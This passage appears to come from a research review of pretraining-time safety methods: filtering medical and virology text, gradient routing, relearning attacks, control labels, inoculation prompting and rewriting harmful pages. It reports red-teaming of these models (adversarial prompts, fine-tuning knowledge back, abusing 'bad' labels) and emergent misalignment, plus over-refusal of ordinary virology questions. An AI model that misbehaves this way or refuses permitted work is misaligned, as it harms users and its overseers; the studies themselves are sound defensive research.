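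The 30-fold figure is easier to trust than the 7,000-fold one. In a series like this, computing power grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown falls outside that range, so the figure probably depends on extrapolation. Loss can also overstate how little a model knows. A model that has never had to predict the word "catheter" will give it a tiny probability, and a small adjustment to its word frequencies might remove much of the extra loss without teaching it any medicine. Shilov and colleagues correct for this effect in their experiments, described below.

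Other tests confirm that the filtered models had lost most of the knowledge. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but about as well as the unfiltered model on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine. Their free-form answers were often fluent but made no sense. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media.

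These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove far more text, but the resulting models were worse at everything and needed more scale to recover.

### Teaching refusal on a subject the model never learned

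A model that answers medical questions with nonsense should decline them instead. Longpre and colleagues found that models pretrained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity, so a model without medical knowledge might also be worse at recognising medical questions.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions in one sentence and to reply normally to general instructions. The medical questions came from HealthSearchQA, a collection of questions that people often type into search engines, and the general instructions came from Alpaca. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, then used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the models refused each held-out question from the two sets.

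The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the model trained with loss masking refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Neither refused notably more of the harmless Alpaca requests than the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model refused Alpaca requests almost as often as medical questions, so it had hardly learned to distinguish them.

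The model trained on the least medical text learned the most accurate refusals. This is the strongest evidence against the view that a developer can control how a model handles a kind of content only if the model has already been trained on it.

Rathi and Radford attribute the result to the simplicity of the task. A model that has never trained on medical tokens only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. This shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because insults are mostly made of words that also appear in harmless training text. Their result is therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that 4chan posts made toxicity easier to steer. The explanation accounts for the success of token removal, but not for why the document-filtered model did worse than the unfiltered model, which was familiar with medical text and so couldn't use the shortcut.

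The format of the refusal also affected the results. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence. Token removal still performed best by a wide margin, but the document-filtered model now seldom refused Alpaca requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model's failure in the main experiment may have more to do with learning to write refusals than with recognising medicine.

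Several things limit what the doubling shows. It implies that the unfiltered model refused at most half of the medical questions even after being trained to refuse them, so the fine-tuning must have been fairly light, and more of it might have closed the gap. The three seeds varied only the fine-tuning, so they don't capture chance differences between pretraining runs. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, and Rathi and Radford did not try to jailbreak the models or fine-tune the refusals away.

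Token removal also left traces of the missing subject. Placeholders marked where medical text had been, and the surrounding sentences about patients and hospitals remained, so the model in effect received a label without the content. Removing the same tokens without leaving placeholders would show whether the placeholders helped.

The biggest limitation is that the models learned to refuse a whole subject. A developer who wants a model to explain how flu vaccines work, but not how to make flu more transmissible, needs it to distinguish between requests within virology. Rathi and Radford's probes suggest that filtered models are poor at such distinctions. They also did not train a model on medical text paired with a label or an example refusal, so their experiment cannot show that removing the text is better than keeping it with either addition.

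### Learning a subject in parts that can be deleted

Filtering produces a single model that lacks knowledge of the subject for all users, including vaccine researchers. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model to store that knowledge in a designated part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

Training normally sends an error signal backwards through the whole network and adjusts every weight a little. Gradient routing blocks part of this signal, depending on the text. For an activation a, the developer chooses a mask m between 0 and 1 and replaces a with

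m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no error signal through. The result always equals a, so the model's predictions don't change. But when m is 0, the text cannot adjust the weights that produced a through this path. Setting m to 0 almost everywhere for virology text forces the model to learn virology in the few places where m is 1.

A developer who has the labels for this could simply filter out the labelled text, but routing has an advantage when some labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees, and tried to remove its ability to predict those stories. Filtering was the most robust to retraining when every such story was labelled. Routing beat filtering when some labels were missing, although it made the model worse at other stories.

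Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled forest stories builds features in the designated units that help predict such stories. Those units are also active on unlabelled forest stories and already predict much of the text, so little error remains to train the rest of the network. Filtering has no such effect, so the model learns from every document the filter misses.

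They also showed that routing can make a concept easier to steer. While training a model with 303 million parameters, they routed the single token "California" to one dimension of the activations that pass between layers. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with the same dimension, and adding one number to it made the model write about California. Li and colleagues had hoped to get a separate direction for toxicity by adding more toxic text. Here a label produced a separate direction without extra text, though for a much simpler concept than toxicity.

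Deletion was less selective in the largest test, in which Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens in a model with 700 million parameters and then deleted the designated units. Loss rose by 1.69 on biological-threat text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the model generally. After brief repair on web text and retraining on two biological-threat documents, loss was still 0.18 higher on biological-threat text and 0.03 higher on web text. The model had permanently lost some knowledge of virology, but the method needed to do less general damage.

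Shilov and colleagues developed a gentler version called selective gradient masking. It lets the error signal pass through the whole network as usual, and only then cancels the updates to particular weights. The rules depend on the label:

| Text | Designated weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Learn | Frozen |
| Labelled as harmless | Switched off | Learn |
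| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

The middle row trains the model to manage without the designated weights, so that deleting them later does less harm.

Shilov and colleagues tested how well a model tolerates missing labels by training small models on stories in English and Spanish and then trying to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 0.965 / 144, or about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

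They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Masking removed more of this knowledge than two filters did at any given level of general performance, even though one of the filters also deleted text on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6%.

The Spanish result probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the missing labels were a random sample, while real classifiers make systematic mistakes. They may miss a whole style of document, such as informal laboratory notes, and absorption might work less well on text that resembles none of the labelled examples.

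*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. A model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, which could be switched on or off in 16 combinations. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as well as filtering the training data would have, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining. With half of the labels discarded, GRAM removed much more of the knowledge than filtering did.

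This would let a developer use one training run to give virologists a fuller model than the public gets. It protects downloadable weights only if the developer deletes the module before releasing them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary and states that no production Claude model uses it. Roland and colleagues measured only next-token prediction, and they list instruction-tuning a GRAM model as an open problem. So nobody has repeated the refusal experiment on such a model, although it would be an obvious test. The model would know the subject and have a labelled place for it until the module was removed, after which it would resemble a filtered model.

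Two other papers use the same masking technique. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into designated experts that the developer can then remove. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applies masking on only a fraction of training steps to produce models in which biology is more or less entangled with other subjects. Masking made biology more separate inside the model, and, as the paper's title indicates, entanglement increases the collateral damage from later removal. This fits Li and colleagues' reasoning about overlapping concepts, but the separation came from labels, not from training on more of the material.

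### The cost of relearning

An attacker with the weights can always teach the subject back, so the practical question is how much training that takes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning take more training by filtering out the subject and also training the model against it. They removed the most medical 20% of FineWeb-Edu. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

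The table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject brought each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The biology model has 254 million parameters and the medical models have about a billion.

| Study and subject | Safeguard | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Post-training unlearning | 13 million |
| | Filter for biology only | 85 million |
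| | Filter for biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| | Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | Document filter | 0.10 million |
| | Document filter, then post-training unlearning | 0.15 million |
| | Token filter | 0.23 million |
| | Document filter plus suppression | 2.09 million |

Document filtering looks hundreds of times more durable in Shilov and colleagues' study than in Glarou and Jaggi's, and this seems to be mainly because the studies used different tests. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, and the attacker had to match its performance on more Wikipedia biology text. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on web pages, but they tested it on research papers from PubMed. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches the style of research papers as well as medicine, so a filtered model can catch up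 on the test before it has relearned much of the subject. Rathi and Radford used a similar test and found that token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as post-training unlearning. Ratios like this within a study are more informative than the absolute numbers.

The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how inefficiently a filtered model acquires medical knowledge from its pretraining data, not how much work an attacker has to do after pretraining.

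In Glarou and Jaggi's study, relearning took 20 times as much training after suppression as after document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in their smallest model. General performance barely changed, though biology suffered somewhat more than under filtering. Coalson and colleagues got a similar benefit from penalising toxic tokens. In both cases, training on the target text as a labelled negative example worked better than leaving it out. Still, the 2.09 million tokens needed for relearning are only 0.010% of what the model saw in pretraining. They amount to some 300 research papers of about 7,000 tokens each, and anyone able to fine-tune a model could easily collect that many on an openly published subject like medicine.

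## Experiments that label text before the model reads it

Filtering discards whatever the classifier flags. A developer can instead keep that text, put a label in front of it during pretraining, and ask the model for harmless text when it is in use. The model still learns to write harmful text, but ideally it does so only when the prompt includes the label for harmful text.

### Control codes

The idea predates concerns about harmful data. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, and began every training sequence with a control code that named its source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. An ordinary language model learns p(text), the probability of a text. CTRL learned the probability of a text given its code:

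p(text | code) = p(token 1 | code) × p(token 2 | token 1, code) × …

The model continued the opening words "A knife" with a scene of terror when they followed the Horror code, and with a satisfied customer's comments when they followed the Reviews code. Web addresses also worked as codes, even invented ones. One invented CNN address described the US president meeting the British prime minister. The model produced a story about George W. Bush when the address contained the year 2007, and one about Donald Trump when it contained 2018.

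Researchers could use the same model to guess where a text came from by checking which code made the text most probable. Small edits could change the guesses. For example, removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." dropped a conspiracy forum from the top three sources.

CTRL's codes described where a text came from. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels that judge the text instead. A classifier scored every sentence in the corpus, and each sentence got a "good" or a "bad" control token in front of it, depending on which side of a threshold its score fell. They call this conditional training. They compared it with filtering, which drops every document whose average score is too poor:

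filtering: maximise Σ log p(document), over acceptable documents only

conditional training: maximise Σ log p(label and sentence | earlier labels and sentences), over all sentences

To use the conditionally trained model, they gave it the "good" token and let it continue from there.

### A perfect label is equivalent to a perfect filter

Suppose that each document has one label, the labels are always right, and the model learns the training distribution exactly. By the definition of conditional probability,

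p(text | good) = p(text and good) / p(good)

If every label is correct, a perfect model given the "good" label assigns zero probability to toxic text and p(text) / p(harmless) to each harmless text. It would assign the same probabilities if it were trained on perfectly filtered data instead. Under these assumptions, labelling can't beat filtering, so any real advantage must come from what an imperfect model learned from the bad text.

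Mistakes in the labels don't change this. If 40 of 1,000 documents (4%) are toxic, a classifier that catches 90% of toxic documents and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag 36 toxic documents and about 19 of the 960 harmless ones. The remaining 945 documents are labelled "good", and 4 of them, or about 0.4%, are toxic. A filter that uses the same classifier keeps the same 945 documents, so both methods aim for text that is about 0.4% toxic.

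Only the labelled model trains on the other 55 documents, about a third of which are harmless. It can learn ordinary grammar and facts from them, as well as what distinguishes the two labelled groups. But it may not learn to separate the groups fully, and may then write toxic text even after the label "good".

When someone in an online argument answers an insult politely, a filter that deletes whole documents may remove the entire exchange. Labelling each sentence instead preserves an example of a good sentence following a bad one, which is useful training for a model whose users may be abusive. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked substantially better with sentence labels than with document labels.

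### Conditional training against filtering

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They ran separate experiments on three goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide.

To measure offensiveness, they sampled 4,096 passages from each model and scored them from 0 to 1 with Detoxify, the classifier that had also labelled the training data. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011, about a thirteenth of that, after conditional training. The conditionally trained model had similar general ability to the ordinary one and was slightly more accurate on LAMBADA. Its passages were somewhat less varied.

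Filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted output on all three goals, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But it did more damage to general ability. On personal information and Python style, filtering produced the models whose predictions differed most from those of a much larger OpenAI model (GPT-3 for personal information and Codex for Python style).

The experiment can't establish that the conditional model did better because it had learned what bad text looks like, since the methods differed in other ways. Filtering removed whole documents, while the labels applied to sentences. The filtered model was also trained on its remaining documents more than once to reach the same number of tokens, so its training text was less varied.

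The thresholds were also very strict. For offensive text, Korbak and colleagues list 0.00056 for conditional training and 0.00078 for filtering, apparently on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1. If so, conditional training labelled a lot of ordinary prose as "bad", and filtering deleted far more than abuse.

The researchers then attacked the models by having another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts that might draw out offensive text. Over ten rounds, it wrote new prompts using the most successful earlier ones as examples. Conditional training and filtering resisted these attacks best across the three goals. Some of the most effective prompts against the ordinary model were strings of abuse, and its replies to them had an average toxicity of 0.96. The most effective prompt against the conditional model scored 0.16 on the same measure. But the scores of all the models were still rising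 after ten rounds, so a longer attack would probably have been more successful.

For offensive text, another method, unlikelihood training, was more robust to these attacks. It lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences, much like the penalty that Coalson and colleagues later applied to toxic tokens. It also left the model with very low accuracy on LAMBADA. Conditional training avoids this trade-off because it never trains the model to predict any text badly.

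### Labels written in plain English

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested labels at a much larger scale. They cut their corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each with Perspective API. They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 96 or 150 million samples (roughly 190 or 300 billion tokens).

The experiments used two kinds of label. MEDA puts a number in front of the sample, "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for clean ones. INST uses a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Samples that scored at least 0.5 counted as toxic and made up 4.14% of the corpus. Samples that scored below 0.1 counted as clean and made up 35%. Samples in between stayed unlabelled. To help the models also work without labels, a tenth of the toxic samples stayed unlabelled too, as did a tenth of the clean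 samples for INST and half of them for MEDA.

For comparison, they trained filtered models on data in which clean samples replaced the toxic ones. The table shows the change, relative to ordinary pretraining, in the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The first three rows are averages over four models.

| Training data | No label in the prompt | "Non-toxic" label in the prompt |
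|---|---|---|
| Filtered | −17% | not tested |
| MEDA | −11% | −54% |
| INST | −8% | −61% |
| Filtered, 8.3 billion parameters | −20% | not tested |
| INST, 8.3 billion parameters | −13% | −70% |

With the label in the prompt, INST did far better than filtering. Without it, most of the gain vanished and filtering did better.

The comparison of 61% with 17% puts filtering at a disadvantage, because the filter removed only samples scoring above 0.5, while the "non-toxic" label marked samples below 0.1. By the argument about perfect labels, the equivalent filter would have kept only the cleanest 35% of the corpus. When Prabhumoye and colleagues tightened the filter to 0.35 for one of their small models, its reduction rose from 18.5% to 37%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter, which kept 22% of documents, also cut a similar measure by 61%. The models and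 prompts were different, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the result suggests that the label had roughly the effect of a very strict filter. The practical advantage of labelling is that the developer didn't have to discard two-thirds of the text, and INST's benchmark scores stayed close to those of ordinary pretraining.

The experiment also lacks a control, because nobody put "This is a non-toxic post" in front of the prompts for the ordinary or filtered models. Those models were trained on plenty of English and might have responded to the sentence too, so some of the 61% may come from the sentence acting as an ordinary instruction.

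The column without labels is the better guide to whether labels contain the influence of bad text. Without labels, INST's output was clearly less clean than a filtered model's, even though INST attached its "toxic" sentence to nine-tenths of the toxic samples. Part of the reason is that INST also labelled clean text, which left few of the cleanest examples unlabelled. Only about 5% of its unlabelled samples came from the cleanest band, compared with 35% of the whole corpus.

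Another version of INST labelled 11% of the clean samples and avoided most of this problem. Only about 0.45% of its unlabelled samples were toxic, so a model that fit the data perfectly would have had nearly all the benefit of filtering without any label in the prompt. The actual reduction in toxicity averaged 10%, compared with 17% for filtering. Evidently, some of what the models learned from labelled toxic text also affected what they wrote without a label.

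This version also needed fewer labels in larger models. With the label in the prompt, it reduced toxicity by 27% to 37% in the smaller models and by 51% to 60% in the models with 1.3 billion parameters. When the clean labels were plentiful, toxicity fell by about 60% in both sizes.

If labelled exposure taught the models what toxicity is, they should have been better at recognising it. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this with four tasks, including whether a text is offensive and whether an insult is intentional. INST improved on ordinary pretraining by 1.3%, but filtering did so by 2.5%. Both figures are weak evidence, because the ordinary models' average scores were between 50 and 54, where 50 is guessing. The 8.3-billion-parameter model did a little better, with almost equal scores for INST (61.7) and filtering (61.0).

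### Labelled text against unlabelled exposure

Li and colleagues compared MEDA and INST with their own model trained on unlabelled 4chan posts.

| Training data | Control | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDA | Label in prompt | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| INST | Label in prompt | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, unlabelled | Instruction in prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
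| 10% 4chan, unlabelled | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |

With weak steering, the 4chan model beat both labelling methods on both tests and had a lower loss. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can get a better result without labels.

That conclusion comes from comparing two setups that differ in both training data and method of control. The labelled models were never steered. With prompting alone, labels do better on ToxiGen, while 4chan exposure does better on RealToxicityPrompts. Steering also improved the model trained on clean data, so it might well have improved the labelled models.

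The labelled models may also have been poor versions of the originals. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as attaching the actual Perspective score to each sentence, but Prabhumoye and colleagues had found that exact scores worked much less well than two fixed values, presumably because each exact number is rare. INST cut the average highest toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by about 30% in Prabhumoye and colleagues' experiments, but Li and colleagues' version barely improved on the clean model's score of 31.15. Li and colleagues probably trained their versions on far less text, and they do not specify which corpus they used. If it was C4 alone, there was very little toxic text to label.

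The obvious experiment is to train one model on labelled 4chan posts and another on the same posts without labels, then prompt and steer both. Until someone runs it, Li and colleagues' table is evidence that steering is powerful, but only weak evidence that labels are unnecessary.

### Web addresses as labels

Judging every sentence requires a classifier, which brings its own biases. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) returned to CTRL's approach and labelled each document with its source website, which most web corpora already record. In their method, MeCo, the model reads the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training. For the last 10%, it reads only the documents, so that it also learns to work without an address.

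The main benefit was faster learning. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with addresses matched an ordinary model's average benchmark score using a third less data. Putting Wikipedia's address in front of the model's output also cut toxicity several-fold compared with an ordinary model given no address. Gao and colleagues also tested the address on the ordinary model, a control missing from the INST experiment. It reduced toxicity there too, but by less, which confirms that part of a label's effect comes from what any model learns about the words in it.

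4chan's address had a broader effect. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 53.6% after 4chan's address, 54.7% with no address, and 60.9% after the address of a trivia site. A source label evidently leads the model to imitate everything typical of the source, including how often its users are right. A developer who uses Wikipedia's address to get politeness will also get an encyclopaedic style.

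Leaving out the final unlabelled phase lowered MeCo's average across ten benchmarks from 56.7% to 50.3% when the model was used without addresses. Ordinary pretraining averaged 55.7%. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training, instead of saving them for a final phase, gave 56.4%. Very coarse labels also helped less, with MeCo averaging 56.2% when each address was reduced to its ending, such as "org". Each figure comes from a single training run, so the half-point differences are much less certain than the five-point drop below ordinary pretraining.

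That drop means the model had learned things from labelled documents that it couldn't fully use without a label. If a classifier wrongly labels medical advice or African-American English as harmful, the model might become worse at them in normal use, though probably less so than if a filter had deleted them. Nobody has measured this for harm labels.

Random strings in place of the addresses improved benchmark scores just as much, so the benefit came from marking which documents belong together rather than from what the addresses mean. This strengthens the suspicion that Li and colleagues' model benefited from 4chan's distinctive style, which could have grouped the posts without any label.

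Gao and colleagues found that the Wikipedia address still worked after 16 billion tokens of training without addresses, so a label can keep its effect through some unlabelled training. They did not study how their labels interact with post-training.

### Labelling only the bad behaviour

After conditional training, someone has to request "good" text every time they use the model. Labelling only the bad examples would be more convenient, because people could then use the model without a label. Researchers have mostly tested this in fine-tuning, under the name inoculation prompting.

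Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent this by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad examples during fine-tuning and leaving it out afterwards. With three narrow datasets, this almost completely prevented the wider misbehaviour, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

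In another paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) offer a rough theory that fine-tuning changes a model only as far as its behaviour differs from the examples. If an instruction already makes the model behave badly, training on bad examples changes it little. On this theory, the best instruction brings out as much as possible of the unwanted trait in the model before fine-tuning, and as little as possible of any trait the developer wants it to learn.

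This explanation can't apply at the start of pretraining, when the model has random weights and can't understand instructions. A label there has to work more simply, by teaching the model that certain text follows a certain marker, so that it doesn't produce the text when the marker is absent. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argue that this simpler effect also explains some of inoculation prompting's reported success. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) report in *Mark, Don't Erase* that Riché and Warncke found that irrelevant instructions reproduced a substantial share of that success, and that rewording the instruction usually weakened it. This is a criticism of inoculation prompting because the model may also tie anything useful in the examples to the marker. Labels in pretraining rely entirely on this effect, and Prabhumoye and colleagues' results without a label suggest that the model can still produce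 the labelled kind of text when the marker is absent.

Two experiments from 2026 apply part of the method earlier in training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" token and taught a 120-billion-parameter base model its meaning by midtraining on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with as much ordinary text. The documents described AI systems that misbehave for research purposes when the token is present and behave well otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

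The model midtrained on documents about several kinds of misbehaviour gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the midtraining. On tests of broader misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Putting the same words in the prompt of a model without the midtraining didn't help, so the token's effect came from the documents.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues report serious weaknesses in the method. An ordinary inoculation prompt was much simpler and worked at least as well. The results didn't hold up reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that merely resembled the ones used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the token. The experiment also doesn't directly test labels on harmful pretraining data, because the harmful examples came in fine-tuning and the midtraining only prepared the model for them.

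Lee and colleagues tested labels on harmful text in models that had already finished training. They continued pretraining the models on papers about biological threats, with a special token before the most hazardous 40% of sentences. They then fine-tuned each model to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent.

For their main model, which has 14 billion parameters, accuracy on the WMDP-Bio test fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, mostly because the model refused to answer. Its average on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model that learned the refusals without the hazardous answers scored 1.9% on WMDP-Bio, but its average on the ordinary questions dropped to 47.9% because it had learned to refuse far too much.

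This seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, whose best refusals came from the model that had never trained on medical words. But their model had to refuse a whole subject, while Lee and colleagues wanted a model that refuses hazardous questions about viruses and answers the rest. Knowing the subject helps with that. On multiple-choice tests, the model that learned only to refuse turned down 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 for the model that also learned the answers.

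Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the share of correct answers to hazardous questions in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge distinguished more sharply between hazardous and ordinary questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs, which is moderate support for the explanation. The result doesn't show how a filtered model would do, because a model trained on wrong answers differs from one that never read about the subject.

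Most of the gain came from fine-tuning rather than labelling. Refusal training alone scored 0.42 on a combined measure of safety and preserved virology knowledge, although its score varied widely between runs. Adding the hazardous answers to fine-tuning raised the score to 0.70, and also labelling the sentences in continued pretraining raised it to 0.83. Labelling from the start of pretraining remains untested.

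### Who controls the label

The most common objection to labelling is that people can use the labels to generate harmful text deliberately. In the example with 1,000 documents, the "bad" pile is 65% toxic, compared with 4% of the whole corpus, so a model that has learned the labels well will produce mostly toxic text on request. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can use their "toxic" label this way. Keskar and colleagues anticipated misuse of CTRL and released it with a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force.

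How serious this is depends on the form of the label and on who runs the model. If the label is an English sentence or a web address, anyone can type it, and a developer can't block every paraphrase. A reserved token is easier to block. Korbak and colleagues set the probability of the "bad" token to zero during generation, and a company that hosts its model can also strip the token from users' messages. Lee and colleagues found that typing their token into a question didn't help an attacker. Refusals of hazardous questions rose from 86.3% to 88.8%, probably because in training the token had always come right before the answer, where a user of a hosted model can't put it.

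A subtler attack leaves the label alone and works through the rest of the prompt. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why ordinary models are vulnerable to this. A model without labels has to guess what kind of text it is continuing:

p(next token | earlier text) = Σ p(next token | earlier text, kind) × p(kind | earlier text)

We can write a language model's prediction as a sum over kinds of text, with each kind weighted by its probability given the earlier text. Whoever writes the earlier text controls those weights, so a few abusive lines can make the model predict the continuation of an abusive conversation. A label is supposed to determine the kind of text, but if it is just another token, a long prompt can still outweigh it.

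Castillo and colleagues therefore gave the labels a separate input. One part of their 3-billion-parameter model reads the labels, and the part that writes text can draw on it but can't change it. The labels were 844 features of meaning, extracted automatically from another model's activations, rather than "good" and "bad". Some were marked as present or absent in each short segment of text. The researchers also spliced together segments from different documents, so that the model would learn to rely on the labels more than on the preceding text. The model was easier to steer than comparable open models, and kept to the requested behaviour under adversarial prompts that caused ordinary prompting and activation steering to fail. A smaller version also outperformed a matched model without the separate input. The method is a promising defence against attacks through the prompt, though the work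 concerns steering in general rather than harmful data.

None of these protections work once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can supply any label. Deleting the "bad" token before release would probably not help much, because the model would still have what it learned from the text that followed the token, and the quarantine experiment suggests that similar wording can elicit it.

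For toxic language, the switch adds little to what misusers can already do, because an ordinary model trained on the same text will produce abuse if the prompt is abusive enough. The switch matters more for dangerous knowledge, because a filtered model has much less of it. Lee and colleagues say their method isn't meant to stop attackers who have the weights, and they suggest combining it with other defences for open models. Keeping hazardous text under a guarded label may be a reasonable trade-off for more precise refusals in a hosted model, but a model that anyone can download would still contain the knowledge, and its developer would be relying on users not to ask for it.

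## Experiments that rewrite harmful text and add warning tags

Maini and colleagues rewrote much of the harmful text in their corpus to explain what was wrong with it, instead of only labelling it. They also inserted warning tags throughout harmful passages and used the tags to screen the model's output. They call the combined method safety pretraining and report that it cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Both figures are for models that had been safety trained and then fine-tuned on school mathematics. About half of the drop came from the new training text, and the rest from the tags combined with a different way of generating answers.

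The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. The model card for a version they shared online, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists 600 billion training tokens in total.

### Scoring and rewriting the corpus

Maini and colleagues first scored web pages for harm, from 0 (suitable for anyone) to 5 (threats, hate speech or instructions for crimes). Even mild swearing is enough for a 1, and amateur medical or financial advice is enough for a 2. A language model with 7 billion parameters and a smaller classifier both scored the text, and the researchers used the higher score. This flags a lot of harmless text, because they cared most about not missing anything harmful. Some of the other models they tried made odd mistakes. One flagged an article about motorised sunglasses for suggesting self-harm, and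 another labelled Christmas worksheets for small children as containing illegal activity.

The score decided what happened to a page:

- Pages scoring 0 stayed as they were.
- A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 as textbook chapters, podcasts or conversations for schoolchildren. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. In one example, a child asks about an old postcard of a lynching and a parent explains the racism behind it.
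- Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and gives a reason. A further step turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson.

The model therefore learns the subjects of the worst pages but not their details. For example, a model that reads a refusal to explain bomb-making learns that people ask how to make bombs and that it should refuse, but not how to make one. For dangerous knowledge, this is closer to filtering plus early refusal training than to exposing the model to harmful text.

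### What each kind of text added

To separate the effects of the components, Maini and colleagues trained a series of models, adding one kind of text at a time. They gave the models safety training, fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, and counted harmful answers to four standard sets of harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning | Average on general benchmarks |
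|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% |

Surprisingly, the model trained only on the safest pages (second row) was more likely to comply with harmful requests than the model trained on everything. This is the main evidence for Maini and colleagues' view that a model has to be exposed to unsafe material to learn how to respond to it.

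The evidence is weaker than it looks because there is only one result per corpus. Distinguishing a five-point gap from chance would take about 740 requests per model, even ignoring chance differences between pretraining runs. The filter was also so strict that it removed any page with a mild swearword, so the result is little evidence of what would happen with a filter that removes only material on weapons.

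Adding the rewritten pages lowered attack success by 10.2 points compared with the safe pages alone, but by only 5.2 points compared with the original corpus. So about half of the gain from rewriting offset the increase caused by filtering. The refusal dialogues lowered attack success by another 8.5 points, and the moral education texts by 2.1. Maini and colleagues describe moral education as bringing the largest gain, and in one place they give the final rate as 20.0% instead of 23.0%. Even at 20.0%, the refusal dialogues would have contributed more. However, the moral education texts are reworked refusal dialogues, and they might have looked more useful if the researchers had added them first.

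None of these models trained on the original harmful pages together with the refusal dialogues. Comparing such a model with the others would show whether the harmful text had to be removed, or whether training on refusal dialogues throughout pretraining is enough.

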